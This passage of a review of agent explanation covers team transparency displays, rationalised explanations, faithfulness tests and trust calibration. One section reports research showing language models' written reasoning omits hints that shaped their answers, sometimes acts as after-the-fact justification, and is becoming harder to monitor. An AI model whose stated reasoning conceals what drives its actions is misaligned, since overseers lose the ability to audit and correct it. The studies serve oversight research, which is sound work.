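| Information passed to the person | Mean completion time |
|---|---|
| Everything the agents shared | 4.92 minutes |
| Only what would change the person's own goals | 4.36 minutes |
| Only that a block had been delivered | 4.72 minutes |

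Li and colleagues conclude that explanation can improve a team's performance and that too much of it can hinder people. Their data support the second claim better. Teams were about 34 seconds faster with filtered messages than with the full set, a statistically significant difference, but their advantage over teams that received almost no messages was not significant. The messages gave an agent's intentions but seldom its reasons, so the results are evidence for announcing plans more than for explaining them.

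In simulations by Singh and colleagues, sharing intentions helped teams most when their tasks were highly interdependent, and sharing knowledge of the world helped most when interdependence was low. This makes sense in a rescue, where someone searching alone benefits from hearing which rooms are empty, while someone waiting to lift a beam needs to know whether a partner is coming. However, all the team members in these simulations were artificial agents, which can process any number of messages without tiring or losing track.

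### When teammates have mixed motives

The players in BW4T all share a goal. Tulli, Correia and colleagues (2019) studied a game in which players could gain by letting the others do the work, in *Effects of Agents’ Transparency on Teamwork*, a paper from the first EXTRAAMAS workshop. One person and two agents formed a band that had to release five albums. From the second round on, each player could improve their instrument, which made the album more likely to succeed, or their marketing, which increased their own profit if the album succeeded.

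The agents followed one of three strategies: always improving their instruments, improving them only after an album had failed, or improving them only if the person did. In the transparent version they stated their strategy, for example "My plan is to always improve the instrument." Otherwise they announced only their current move.

Stating the strategy had no significant effect on how often people cooperated (p = 0.573). Its effect on trust, which participants rated from 1 to 7, depended on what the strategy was:

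| The agents cooperated | Trust when they announced only the move | Trust when they stated the strategy |
|---|---|---|
| Always | 5.98 | 4.90 |
| Only after a failure | 3.81 | 4.89 |
| Only if the person did | 4.95 | 5.51 |

The overall pattern was statistically significant, but the changes for individual strategies were not. People also identified more with the group when agents that cooperated only after a failure disclosed that strategy. Stating the rule may have made apparently selfish behaviour look predictable. Tulli and colleagues were less sure why openness seemed to harm the agents that always cooperated, but suggested that people may have found that strategy unlike anything a human would choose.

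These results are tentative. The researchers recruited 120 people and excluded 40 who had not finished or had failed checks on their attention and understanding. That left 52 people with transparent agents but only 28 with non-transparent ones, including six whose agents always cooperated without disclosing that strategy. The groups may therefore have differed in ways other than what the agents told them.

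### Showing information without waiting for questions

Most of the designs in earlier sections produce an explanation when someone asks for one. In a busy team, people may have no time to ask, or may not realise that they need to know something. According to earlier studies cited by Butchibabu (2016), members of high-performing human teams share information before their teammates need it.

A rival design applies the same principle to agents by keeping the relevant information on display. *Situation Awareness–Based Agent Transparency* (Chen, Procci and colleagues, 2014) sets out what such a display should contain. Its model, SAT, adapts Mica Endsley's theory of situation awareness, in which a person perceives what is happening, understands what it means and projects what will happen next. SAT has a level of information to support each of these.

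The US Army's Autonomous Squad Member, a simulated robot that carries supplies for soldiers on foot, provides an example. Chen, Lakhmani and colleagues (2018), in *Situation awareness-based agent transparency and human-autonomy teaming effectiveness*, describe its display, which uses icons so that soldiers can take it in at a glance:

| Level | What the agent conveys | On the robot's display |
|---|---|---|
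| 1 | Its current state, goals and plans | Its location, destination and remaining resources, and what it perceives of its surroundings and the squad |
| 2 | Its reasoning and the constraints on it | The main motive for its current action, such as saving time |
| 3 | What it expects to happen, and how sure it is | Its predicted arrival time and use of resources, with halos around icons to mark uncertainty |

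Suppose the robot turns off the direct route. Without stopping to question it, a soldier can see from level 1 where it is heading, from level 2 that it is trying to save fuel, and from level 3 that it will arrive ten minutes late. Chen and colleagues add that a display does not always need all three levels. Someone with little time may need only levels 1 and 3, the proposed action and its expected outcome.

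In an experiment, participants watched for threats in a simulated environment while keeping track of the robot. They understood its reasoning and predicted its future state better when the display showed all three levels than when it showed only levels 1 and 2. Adding the halos brought no further benefit. Participants did not report a higher workload with the fuller displays.

Adding detail can also make an explanation less useful. RoboLeader, an agent that helped people guide a convoy of robotic vehicles, recommended changes of route. When participants knew little about the alternative route, a short reason such as "Dense fog ahead" improved their choices. Adding the age of the information, as in "Dense fog ahead, 1 hour", removed the benefit, possibly because people were unsure how to interpret the time. In a second experiment, participants had information about both routes, and the reasons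 gave no clear advantage. Reasons probably help less when people can already see the facts behind them.

A display also sends information in only one direction. Chen, Lakhmani and colleagues therefore extended SAT so that people and agents share their goals, reasoning and expectations with each other. For example, an agent might show that its plan avoids a road because of a reported threat. An operator with newer intelligence could then tell it to ignore the threat and plan again. Without the level 2 information, the operator might never realise that the plan was based on an outdated report.

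### Explaining what the agent perceived

An agent's reason for an action does not show whether its information is correct. The dialogue with the rover, for example, could go no further than the rover's perception that the terrain was unsafe. Neerincx and colleagues address this by separating perceptual explanations of how an agent interpreted its input from cognitive explanations of why it chose an action. Cognitive explanations often use beliefs and goals, while perceptual explanations usually concern parts of the agent without readable rules, such as a neural network that classifies images.

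They propose two kinds of perceptual explanation. One is a measure of confidence that people can understand intuitively, and the other is a contrastive explanation, which identifies what separates the agent's conclusion from an alternative. For example, a robot might report a casualty behind a wall. Its cognitive explanation is that it is moving towards the wall because its goal is to reach the casualty. Its perceptual explanation might be that it has fairly high confidence that the heat source is a person and not a radiator, because the source is moving.

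The two kinds of explanation help with different decisions. If a firefighter accepts that there is a casualty and only wants to avoid duplicating the robot's work, knowing the robot's goal is enough. If the crew has to leave another room unsearched to help the robot, they need the evidence for the casualty more than the goal, which everyone can guess.

### Choosing a design for a busy team

A continuous display works best for information that changes often and that several people depend on, such as where a robot is, what it is doing and when it will finish. People can check it when they have time, without being interrupted. It works less well for long chains of reasons, which take time to read and may hide the one item that matters. In two studies of an agent that planned missions for several unmanned vehicles, people made the best decisions when the display showed the most information. They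 took no longer to decide in the first study, but they responded more slowly in the second, which used a slightly different interface. That delay might be acceptable while a team is planning but dangerous once it has started the task.

Messages suit events that should change what someone does next. The BW4T results support sending teammates the plans that affect their own work and filtering out the rest, especially when two members have to act together. Answers on request are better for surprising actions and for doubts about what the agent perceived, if someone has time to ask. A full account of the agent's reasons can usually wait until after the mission, as it did in Debrief and the Army training systems.

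Verhagen's recent work on firefighting combines several of these designs. Crews often steer robots by camera, which is difficult in thick smoke. Verhagen's system, TEAMS, instead proposes where the robot should go next, explains why, and then drives it there autonomously. The crew receives an explanation at each point where it might want to intervene, without having to follow every movement. Verhagen considers user training and further software work important for improving the system.

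## Does the explanation have to come from what caused the action?

When a rescue robot proposes to search the kitchen and says that its sensors show two people there, the crew will assume that the readings led to the proposal. Designers disagree about whether that has to be true. Those who work with BDI agents take the reason from the mechanism that chose the action. Others reconstruct the reason by experiment, as Debrief did, or by observing the agent from outside. Upol Ehsan, Brent Harrison and their colleagues argued that a plausible account can be enough, even if the agent chose its action in some other way. In their approach, called rationalisation, a separate program gives the reason a person would have given for the same action.

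### What each design has to work with

The table leaves out explanation languages, dialogues and team displays, because these convey reasons that one of the other designs has to supply.

| Design | What it has access to | Does it work with a finished system? | Cost at run time | How it can be wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Replaying decisions | The agent's program and its saved states | Only if the program can save its state and rerun offline | Recording during the task, reruns afterwards | It misses absences, and reasons that were each enough alone |
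| Reporting beliefs and goals | The agent's stored beliefs, goals and plans | Only if the agent already stores them | Keeping a log | The designer's labels may not match what the code does |
| Observing from outside | Actions, messages and whatever else the inserted code can read | Yes | Extra code at every observed event | It can mistake order for cause |
| Correcting the listener's model | The agent's planning model and an estimate of the listener's | Yes, if a program can read the planning model | Seconds to hours of search for each explanation | Either model may be wrong |
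| Describing a policy in words | A record of states and actions, and a list of phrases | Yes | Recording, then a search for each question | It can mistake a coincidence for a rule |
| Splitting the reward | Separate Q-values that the agent adds up | No, the agent has to learn them separately | Several estimates for each action instead of one | The agent may have learned the values badly |
| Rationalisation | States, actions and people's remarks about similar actions | Yes, after people have supplied the remarks | One quick translation for each action | The reason may have nothing to do with the choice |

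Designs that are easier to add to any finished agent generally have a weaker connection to the agent's actual choice. AgentSpeaX, which explains BDI agents from the plans they executed, is a partial exception. Winikoff and colleagues collect the record it uses through two extended components of the Jason platform, so programmers only have to select these components and don't have to change their own code. But this works only for agents written in Jason.

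### The case for a plausible account

Ehsan, Harrison and colleagues (2017), in *Rationalization*, observe that people do not always have full access to the reasons for their own behaviour and, when pressed, make up a plausible explanation. Others still accept that explanation as giving some insight into the speaker's mind. Robots arguably should not have to meet a higher standard than people do.

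A faithful answer may also be useless to the listener. An agent trained by Q-learning could truthfully reply that its action had the highest Q-value, which would mean nothing to most bystanders. Gimenez-Abalos describes this as a general conflict between reliability and readability. The most reliable explanation of an opaque agent would be its complete code, and the most readable would be a simplified description that might mislead. Rationalisation gives up accuracy for readability and speed. Ehsan and colleagues acknowledged this and said that users who needed more accuracy might need other explanations as well.

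They demonstrated the idea with Frogger, an arcade game in which a frog crosses a busy road and then a river of floating logs. Twelve people played while thinking aloud, which produced 225 moves paired with spoken reasons. From these remarks the researchers wrote a grammar, a set of rules that generates a suitable sentence for each move in each situation. They used its sentences to train a neural network of a kind common in machine translation. Given the situation before a move, the move itself and the situation after it, the network produced a reason in English.

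On moves held back for testing, the network's sentence matched the correct grammar rule in 69% to 80% of cases, depending on how crowded the map was. Always choosing the most common rule would have been right in 17% to 20% of cases. These figures measure whether a sentence suited the situation, judged by what human players say, not whether the agent had used that reason. The network's input also included the result of the move, which did not yet exist when the agent chose the move.

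Fifty-three people then imagined they had to stay inside a protective dome and rely on robots to fetch their food. They watched videos of three robots performing the task identically, sometimes succeeding and sometimes failing. One robot gave rationalisations, another only announced its moves ("I will move right"), and the third displayed only numbers. Participants ranked the rationalising robot significantly above the one that announced its moves (p = 0.006) and the one that displayed numbers (p < 0.001). One person said the rationalising robot felt like "a friend rather than a robot".

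*Human-centered Explainable AI* (2020) later described this stage of the project as an existence proof that a program could generate satisfactory rationales. It was, but neither of the other robots gave a reason in words, so the ranking shows only that people prefer a reason to none. A fair test of rationalisation would have included a robot that gave its true reasons in equally good English.

### Why ratings cannot detect a false reason

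The participants saw a video and a sentence. If the robot had made the same moves for a different reason, the video and the sentence would have been the same, and so would the ratings.

In a larger follow-up, *Automated Rationale Generation*, Ehsan, Tambwekar and colleagues (2019) collected more than 2,000 moves and the reasons for them from 60 players, and trained a network directly on this data. Then 128 people watched five moves and rated the reasons offered for each. They rated the network's reasons well above remarks picked at random from other players, though below the best human ones. One statement they rated was that the reason had helped them understand why the agent behaved as it did. But the five moves came from human players, so the network's sentences could not have given an agent's true reasons.

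The follow-up also compared two versions of the network, one that received only the squares close to the frog and one that received the whole board. The researchers had found that a Q-learning agent could play well when it saw only a limited area around the frog. For such an agent, any reason that mentioned something outside that area would be false. Yet when 65 other people compared the two versions, 48 said the whole-board reasons made them more confident in the agent, and 15 chose the reasons based on nearby squares. The whole-board reasons seemed more thoughtful and showed more planning.

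Participants also preferred the whole-board version, by 46 to 17, for a robot that had just made a mistake. One participant wanted to find the faulty step and "fix a problem within that reasoning". If the explanation is a rationalisation, the faulty step might exist only in the translator's sentence, and correcting it would not stop the robot from making the same mistake again.

The comparison with people has a similar weakness. A colleague's made-up reason is often useful because the colleague and the listener think in similar ways, so the reason the listener would have had is a fair guess at the colleague's real one. But Ehsan and colleagues themselves noted in *Rationalization* that learning algorithms do not learn to play Frogger the way people do.

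### A test of faithfulness

If an explanation names what produced an action, changing what it names should change the action. A tester can check this by changing only the stated reason, letting the agent choose again, and seeing whether it acts differently. Debrief used this experiment to find reasons, but it can also check reasons from other sources. The tester must change the agent's own situation or memory. Editing a sentence in a separate explanation program would prove nothing, because the agent never reads it.

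Suppose the delivery robot takes the ramp one evening, carrying a fragile parcel, while the lift is broken. The table gives a hypothetical version of the robot for each design.

| Design | Stated reason | What the tester changes | Does the robot still take the ramp? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replaying decisions | The lift was broken | The belief about the lift | No |
| Reporting beliefs and goals | It believed that the lift was broken | The belief about the lift | No |
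| Observing from outside | A message about the lift arrived just before it turned | Deletes the message | Yes, if its camera had already detected an "out of order" sign |
| Correcting the listener's model | The lift is broken, which the listener did not know | Marks the lift as working in the robot's planning model | No |
| Describing a policy in words | It was dark | Turns on the lights | Yes |
| Splitting the reward | Delivery was more likely by the ramp | Makes the two delivery values equal | No |
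| Rationalisation | Ramps are gentler on fragile parcels | Swaps in a sturdy parcel | Yes |

A replayed reason automatically passes the test, since the design found it by the same experiment. The description of the policy fails because, while the program was observing, the lift happened to break down only at night. The rationalisation fails here, but the translator might just as easily have mentioned the lift and passed, depending on whether the robot happened to choose as a person would.

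A true reason can fail the test if another reason was enough by itself, as with Debrief's redundant evidence about the enemy aircraft. An explanation can also pass while leaving out something important. To find an omission, the tester must change something the explanation does not mention. If the robot also avoids the lift whenever it carries a fragile parcel, repairing the lift will make no difference until the tester also replaces the parcel with a sturdy one. All explanations leave out some causes, such as the robot's charged battery, so an omission matters only if the listener would have wanted to know it.

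### When a belief has the wrong name

A BDI agent's report can mislead a person even when it cites the same entries that the agent's program used, because the person understands those entries through the names the designer gave them. Suppose a programmer makes a robot store the belief `lift_broken` whenever the building's network fails to reply within two seconds. If the network is overloaded one evening, the robot takes the ramp and explains that the lift is broken, even though the lift is working normally.

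If a tester deletes the belief from the robot's memory, the robot takes the lift, so the explanation passes. If the tester instead repairs or breaks the lift while the network is silent, the robot still takes the ramp. The memory entry did cause the choice, but it is named for the state of the lift and actually depends on the network. A caretaker who believed the robot would call a lift mechanic when the network needed attention. A proper test therefore has to change the thing the listener thinks the explanation describes, in this case the lift, as well as the entry in memory.

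A more careful record of the agent's execution does not solve this problem, because a program like AgentSpeaX cannot check whether `lift_broken` is a good name. According to Winikoff and colleagues, AgentSpeaX also ignores internal actions, such as calculations, if nobody has described their conditions and effects. It can trace a belief that follows from a simple rule, such as that a room is dirty if there is visible debris, but not one that comes from a long or recursive chain of rules. If the decisive step was one that AgentSpeaX ignores or cannot trace, the explanation would contain only true statements but omit that step.

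### What language models write before they act

Many current agents run on language models, which often write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they act. This text resembles a BDI agent's beliefs in that it can affect the action, because the model reads its own text as it continues. It also resembles a rationalisation, because models learn from human writing what a good reason sounds like. Researchers can easily test which comparison fits better by editing the text before the model acts.

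*The belief-action gap in language model agents* (2026) reports an experiment in which researchers gave an agent the prompt for one decision and the beginning of the reasoning from another, which had led to a different action. They tested 396 of these mismatches, cutting off the borrowed reasoning after about 10%, 50% or 90% of its length. The agent assigned a probability of 0.60 to 0.67 to the action that matched the borrowed reasoning, compared with 0.13 to 0.17 for the action it had originally chosen for the prompt. The borrowed text clearly influenced the choice, but less so when the agent's preference for an action was stronger.

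*Agentic Critical Training* (2026) inserted a plausible but wrong reason into 400 choices in simulated household tasks. The original model took the wrong action 81.75% of the time, compared with 28.25% for a version trained to judge actions critically. The second model is the better household agent, but its lower error rate is ambiguous evidence that its explanations are faithful. It may have weighed the wrong reason and rejected it, or its written reasons may have little effect on what it does.

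Written reasoning seems to matter most when the model needs it to work something out. *Computation, Not Memory* (2026) tested small models on whether to move a file that might be locked. In one version, the lock's status had changed since the start of the log. When one of the models, Qwen3-8B, answered immediately, it tended to rely on the outdated status, and moved the file in 17 cases where it was locked and 4 where it was unlocked. When it wrote out its reasoning first, it moved the file in 4 locked cases and 37 unlocked ones.

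*Project Ariadne* (2026) describes a contrasting case in which the model probably already had an answer. The researchers forced an agent to accept the premise that humans are not changing the climate, but its final answer was almost identical to the original (similarity 0.97 out of 1). They concluded that the reasoning was a justification added afterwards. The model may instead have noticed the false premise and corrected for it, but either way the stated premise did not determine the answer.

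These experiments test whether the reasons in the text matter, while others test whether the text leaves out reasons that matter. In the latter, researchers add a hint to a question and, if it changes the model's answer, check whether the model's reasoning mentions it. In *Are DeepSeek R1 And Other Reasoning Models More Faithful?*, Chua and Evans (2025) found that the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 described the influence of such a hint 59% of the time, compared with 7% for a DeepSeek model without reasoning training.

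Other hint experiments on DeepSeek-R1 have given quite different figures. Anthropic's *Reasoning models don't always say what they think* (2025) found that the model acknowledged the hint 39% of the time, while *Lie to Me* (2026) reports 74.8%. The later study used more obvious hints and counted more kinds of statement as an acknowledgement, and the model may have changed between the studies. No single percentage therefore describes how faithful a model is. But even at the highest rate, the model failed to mention the hint in about a quarter of the answers the hint had influenced.

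A model's text can affect its action and still omit another cause. It is more than a rationalisation but less complete than a log of a BDI agent's beliefs and plans. Longer reasoning does not clearly help. *Monitoring Monitorability* found that longer chains of thought usually made misbehaviour easier to detect. In *Project Ariadne*, however, answers to general-knowledge questions that came with longer reasoning changed less when the researchers altered a premise. Both findings can be true because a text may contain clues to misbehaviour without controlling the answer.

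Written reasoning may also become a worse guide as models improve. In December 2026, *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor*, from the British government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI), reported that several properties that let people follow what models are doing were weakening. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues add in the accompanying technical report, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (2026), that some were weakening faster than they had anticipated.

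According to a Chinese news report on the findings, 凤凰网科技's *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026), OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved, without writing any steps, mathematics problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes. The limit for models tested earlier was about 6 minutes, and Qwen3-8B had to write to keep track of one lock. A model that can solve 40-minute problems without writing has less need for its text, so the text could be less faithful to the computation that produced the answer.

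OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) traces this ability to better initial training on text and some changes in model design. Reinforcement learning and training on text that other models wrote can also give models more control over what their reasoning contains. The researchers expect both trends to make written reasoning less useful for monitoring more intelligent systems.

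### What would settle the question

Ehsan and colleagues proposed adding more and more errors to an agent's rationalisations to find out when people lose confidence in it. That would measure how much falsehood listeners tolerate, but not whether it harms them. A more useful experiment would start with an agent whose real reasons the researchers had built in. One group would hear those reasons, and another would hear plausible false ones in equally good English. Both groups would then predict what the agent does next, or try to repair it.

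People who believe a false reason for an agent's behavior will predict wrongly whenever the true reason would lead to a different action from the false one. The studies so far do not show how often such cases occur in ordinary use. If they are rare, a plausible explanation may be good enough for a bystander, but not for an engineer who has to find a fault.

For language models, researchers would have to change both the stated and the unstated reasons in the same decisions, and repeat the tests for each new model. They could also try to train models to be more faithful. *Monitorability Is Trainable* (Bakker and Anwar, 2026) describes a method that rewards a model when its reasoning is informative about its output. In the paper's tests, the reasoning and the output became more consistent, and the reasoning became more relevant to the final answer. But text can be informative without being a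 cause, just as a newspaper can report the score of a match without having affected it. Swapping the reasoning after such training would show whether the model had come to depend on it or had only learned to report its answers better.

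## Do explanations lead people to trust agents the right amount?

People can seldom check an agent's reasons, but they still have to decide whether to act on its advice. Many researchers judge an explanation successful if it makes people trust the agent more. Anjomshoae and colleagues reviewed 62 papers and found that 22 gave trust as a reason for providing explanations. They describe this aim as increasing the user's trust.

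Some argue that explanations should increase trust because people often ignore machines that are better at a task than they are. Critics reply that people also follow machines that are wrong, so explanations should instead produce calibrated trust, which rises and falls with the agent's reliability. By that standard, an explanation works if it lowers trust by revealing a mistake.

### Trust, reliance and their errors

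Trust is an attitude, a belief that an agent is capable, well-meaning and honest. Reliance is behaviour, such as following the agent's advice or leaving a task to it. Researchers usually measure trust with questionnaires and reliance by counting decisions. People's reliance on an agent can differ from their trust in it. *Trust Calibration within a Human-Robot Team* (Wang, Pynadath and Hill, 2016) cites an experiment by Salem and colleagues in which people complied with an incompetent robot when the consequences were fairly trivial.

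Over-reliance means accepting wrong advice, and under-reliance means rejecting correct advice. The older terms for these are misuse and disuse. According to *AI Knows Best?* (2025), both are common.

In an invented example, a robot tells a firefighter whether each of 100 rooms is safe to enter, and is right about 70 of them. The table shows the firefighter's decisions before and after the robot starts adding persuasive explanations.

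| | Firefighter accepts | Firefighter rejects |
|---|---|---|
| 70 correct recommendations | Appropriate reliance: 56 before, 63 after | Under-reliance: 14 before, 7 after |
| 30 wrong recommendations | Over-reliance: 9 before, 24 after | Appropriate rejection: 21 before, 6 after |

The firefighter accepts 65 recommendations before and 87 after, and would probably report more trust in a questionnaire. But correct decisions fall from 77 (56 + 21) to 69 (63 + 6).

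Suppose better explanations instead led the firefighter to accept 63 correct recommendations and only 3 wrong ones. Correct decisions would rise to 90, but the firefighter would accept 66 recommendations in total, almost the same as before. Neither a trust rating nor a count of acceptances can therefore show whether trust is calibrated. Researchers have to count decisions about correct and wrong recommendations separately, which is possible only if the agent is sometimes wrong.

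### A robot that reports its confidence

Wang and colleagues (not the Wang who studied household robots) simulated a robot that scouted a town with a human partner. Each mission covered eight buildings. The robot scanned a building with a chemical sensor, a camera and a microphone, then declared it safe or dangerous. The person then decided whether to spend about 30 seconds putting on protective gear. Entering a dangerous building without the gear was fatal, and the team had to start the town again.

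The robot made its recommendations using a partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP). This is an MDP in which the agent cannot see the true state, such as whether gunmen are inside, and must estimate the probability of each possibility from its sensor readings. The researchers wrote sentence templates for the model's parts so the robot could generate explanations automatically. It could give the probability behind its decision, as in "I am 78% confident about this assessment", or report what its sensors had detected.

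Some participants worked with a robot that was always right. Others worked with a robot whose faulty camera sometimes missed gunmen, so it declared dangerous buildings safe. This robot was wrong 16.7% of the time, or for 4 of the 24 buildings in three missions.

The paper analysed data from 140 people recruited online. A second paper by the same team, *The Impact of POMDP-Generated Explanations on Trust and Performance in Human-Robot Teams* (2016), analysed data from 202 people and included one more type of explanation. The groups that appear in both papers have almost identical results, so the two papers seem to draw on the same data. The table shows the results for the unreliable robot.

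| Explanation | Trust in its ability (1 to 7) | Recommendations followed | Correct decisions | Missions completed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4.31 | 74.2% | 71.9% | 52.2% |
| Readings from two sensors | 4.28 | 77.0% | 74.0% | 43.0% |
| Readings from three sensors | 6.07 | 81.5% | 87.0% | 93.7% |
| Confidence level | 6.15 | 84.6% | 91.9% | 97.0% |

The two-sensor explanation reported only the chemical sensor and the camera, so someone who realised the camera was faulty still could not tell whether gunmen were inside. The three-sensor version added the microphone, which might pick up a suspicious conversation when the camera showed nothing. The confidence level also helped. The robot became less sure of its decision when the camera contradicted the other sensors, so a low percentage was a useful warning.

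A person who always obeyed this robot would have been right about 83% of the time. People who received no explanation did worse, and people who received confidence levels did better. If the robot was wrong equally often in every group, the figures imply that people without explanations followed about 78% of its correct recommendations and 57% of its wrong ones, while people with confidence levels followed about 96% of the correct ones and 28% of the wrong ones. These estimates are rough because restarted missions may have changed the mix of buildings, but they suggest that over-reliance and under-reliance were both lower with confidence levels.

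The trust ratings look less reassuring, because people given confidence levels trusted the faulty robot almost as much as the perfect one. Without explanations, they rated the perfect robot 6.39 and the faulty one 4.31. With confidence levels, the ratings were 6.18 and 6.15. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that this may seem problematic, and suggest that a robot that helps people spot its mistakes is more useful than one that doesn't. That is a fair reason to value the robot as a partner, but it would be a mistake to use the same rating to decide whether it could work alone, since the faulty robot still misjudged one building in six.

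People who received confidence levels also felt that they understood how the robot made decisions, which concerned the researchers. A percentage does not explain how the robot reached a decision, and nobody could use it to discover that the camera needed repair. The experiment did not test whether anyone's understanding was correct.

The comparison has two weaknesses. The researchers first tested the groups with no explanation and two-sensor explanations, then added the other two groups after seeing the early results. In the larger analysis, all 18 people excluded for incomplete answers had been in groups with explanations. If people who found the explanations tiresome were more likely to give up, the results would look too favourable. Neither problem seems large enough to account for a rise in mission success from 52% to 97%.

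### A planner that lacks the latest information

*Intelligent Agent Transparency In Human-Agent Teaming For Multi-Uxv Management* (Mercado, Rupp and colleagues, 2016) reports the first of the two mission-planning studies mentioned earlier. Participants directed several unmanned vehicles. For every mission, an agent proposed two plans and recommended one. Each participant completed eight missions at each of three levels of transparency.

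The agent was wrong in three missions out of every eight, so this experiment could also measure calibration. It was wrong when outside information, such as the commander's intentions or new intelligence, made the other plan better. *The Operationalisation of Agent Transparency and Evidence for Its Impact* (Bhaskara, 2017) reports how often people accepted right recommendations and rejected wrong ones. The first row below is derived from the gains given in that paper, and the last column combines the two rates, weighted five to three to match the ratio of right to wrong recommendations.

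| What the display showed | Accepted when right | Rejected when wrong | All correct decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| The plan | 76% | 55% | 68% |
| The plan and the reasons for it | 87% | 67% | 80% |
| The plan, the reasons and what was uncertain | 89% | 81% | 86% |

The reasons helped people judge both good and bad plans. Adding notes about uncertainty, such as "It is uncertain how fog will affect speed", helped them reject bad plans but hardly changed how often they accepted good ones. Participants also trusted the agent's suggestions more with the fullest display than with the plainest, so trust and good decisions rose together.

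However, everything on the display was accurate, although the agent's reasons were incomplete. Participants could also compare those reasons with the messages they had received. The experiment therefore did not test how people would respond to false reasons, such as a plausible rationalisation.

In the RoboLeader experiment, a short reason helped people avoid bad routes, but adding the age of the report undid the benefit. Bhaskara notes that people who received only the short reason gave the lowest trust ratings and those who also learned the report's age gave the highest, though the trend was slight (p = 0.046). A designer who chose between these displays by trust alone would have picked the one that made people more likely to accept bad advice.

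### Watching a robot's priorities

*Improving Robot Transparency* (Wortham, Theodorou and Bryson, 2017) studied people who had never encountered R5, a small tracked robot that roamed a pen looking for humans. R5 had six drives in order of priority, including sleeping to save its battery, protecting its motors, avoiding obstacles and detecting people. A sensor reading could activate a higher-priority drive and interrupt a lower one. A screen showed the drives and highlighted the active one.

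Forty-five people watched a video of the robot R5, and another 55 watched R5 live at a science centre in Bristol. In each setting, about half could see the screen. Participants then described what the robot was doing and why. A researcher who did not know which group they were in scored their answers for accuracy.

| | Without the screen | With the screen |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, video (0 to 6) | 1.86 | 3.39 |
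| Accuracy, live (0 to 6) | 1.89 | 3.52 |
| Felt they understood its objective, video | 68% | 74% |
| Felt they understood its objective, live | 50% | 89% |

The gains in accuracy were statistically significant in both settings, although the screen gave no reasons in words. Some observers still greatly overestimated the robot. One thought it was building a 3D map and might be about to throw something into a bucket. Among live observers with the screen, 89% felt they understood what the robot was trying to do, although their average score was just over half the available marks.

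R5 gave no advice and the experiment included no planned errors, so participants had nothing to accept or reject. The results are good evidence that a live display improves understanding, but they do not show whether observers would have relied on R5 appropriately. Someone who knows that the robot detects people by their heat might search again behind a cold wall, or might decide that the robot's priorities are sensible and its work needs no checking.

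### Persuasion, workload and reliable agents

An explanation can persuade people even when the advice is bad. Wang and colleagues cite a 2003 study by Dzindolet and colleagues in which people received an explanation before using an unreliable system. The explanation raised their trust even though it was not designed to help them recognise bad advice, so it served more or less as an excuse.

*Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026) found a similar problem with explanations written by language models. People relied more on an AI's predictions when they came with persuasive explanations, but reliance on inaccurate predictions rose as much as reliance on accurate ones, and in some cases more. On average, people's decisions did not become more accurate, and their confidence did not match their accuracy any better.

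The best reply to this objection is the two-sensor explanation, which was fluent, relevant and drawn from the robot's own model, but raised neither trust nor performance. People trusted the faulty robot more only when its explanation helped them decide what to do. *AI Knows Best?* also cites research in which causal explanations helped people recognise when an AI was wrong, and notes that people question a decision more when its visual and written explanations conflict. These findings suggest that explanations help people catch errors when they include evidence that can count against the advice, rather than only arguments for it.

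Another objection is that explanations add to people's workload. *Robot Transparency and Anthropomorphic Attribute Effects on Human–Robot Interactions* describes how they could raise or lower it, since extra information takes effort to process but can also save people from having to guess why a robot has done something odd. Van de Merwe, Mallam and Nazir (2022) reviewed 17 experiments, about half of them military, in *Agent Transparency, Situation Awareness, Mental Workload, and Operator Performance*. They found a promising trend towards better performance without more mental workload when people responded to an agent's proposals or supervised it. Mercado and colleagues also found no increase in workload.

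These results mostly resolve the objection for displays designed by specialists, which people can take in quickly, but they do not cover long written arguments. In the experiments with language models, persuasive explanations made response times longer and more variable without improving decisions.

A third objection is that explanations help only when the agent is unreliable. With the perfect robot, none of the explanations significantly affected trust, understanding or performance. This weakens the argument that explanations will persuade people to use good machines they would otherwise ignore. But there was little room for improvement, because people who received no explanation already followed 93.4% of the robot's recommendations.

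Users also don't know in advance that an agent is perfect. Van de Merwe and colleagues describe an "automation conundrum", in which more reliable automation makes its supervisor less likely to notice critical information and step in when necessary. An explanation might therefore matter most for an agent that seldom fails, but someone who has read many explanations of correct decisions may no longer be reading carefully when the agent makes a mistake. The experiments provide little evidence about such agents, since their faulty agents erred in 17% and 37.5% of cases.

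### Evidence from 2025 and 2026

*The Effect of Explainable AI-based Decision Support on Human Task Performance* (Haag, 2025) is a meta-analysis of experiments on classification tasks. People performed better with support from AI that provided explanations, but the explanations were "not the decisive driver" of the improvement. The type of explanation made little difference. The journal version (Haag, 2026) covers 4,589 participants and reports larger gains in studies with a higher risk of bias.

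The journal version mainly compares people who have explained AI support with people who have no support. Suppose people make 60% of decisions correctly alone, 75% with an AI's recommendations, and 75% with recommendations and explanations. The comparison would show a gain of 15 points, all of it from the recommendations. *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* cites an earlier meta-analysis by Schemmer and colleagues that directly compared AI support with and without explanations, and found that explanations often do not improve performance beyond the predictions alone.

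*Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) separates the two effects within one decision by showing the prediction and the explanation in stages. It concludes that different tasks may need different kinds of support, and that evaluations should measure both how much people trust the AI and how well they recover from its errors.

Changing the explanation may also be less useful than changing something else. Cau and Spano compared explanations of single decisions with explanations of the whole model, in user studies on loan approval and screening job candidates. The AI's confidence was the strongest predictor of accuracy and over-reliance. In the robot experiment, a single percentage likewise worked as well as a report from three sensors.

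Practice may matter too. *Fostering human learning is crucial for boosting human–AI synergy* (2025) starts from a meta-analysis in which people working with AI did not, on average, outperform the better of the two working alone. It argues that this pessimistic result comes from paying too little attention to how people learn. Wang's participants could learn, because they found out whether the robot had been right each time they entered a building. They could work out, say, that the robot was less reliable when its confidence was below 75%. Verhagen reports first evidence that the way people and agents depend on each other also influences trust calibration, and suggests that acting jointly makes it more accurate.

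The 2016 results still support the narrow claim that people rely on a fallible agent more appropriately when it shows them its uncertainty, conflicting evidence or the assumptions behind its plan. Later evidence does not contradict this, since much of it concerns classification tasks and written arguments rather than robots. But it does not support the broader assumption that adding explanations to an agent will improve people's decisions, and it does not justify treating higher trust as a sign of better decisions.

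## Can explanations of single agents explain a whole system?

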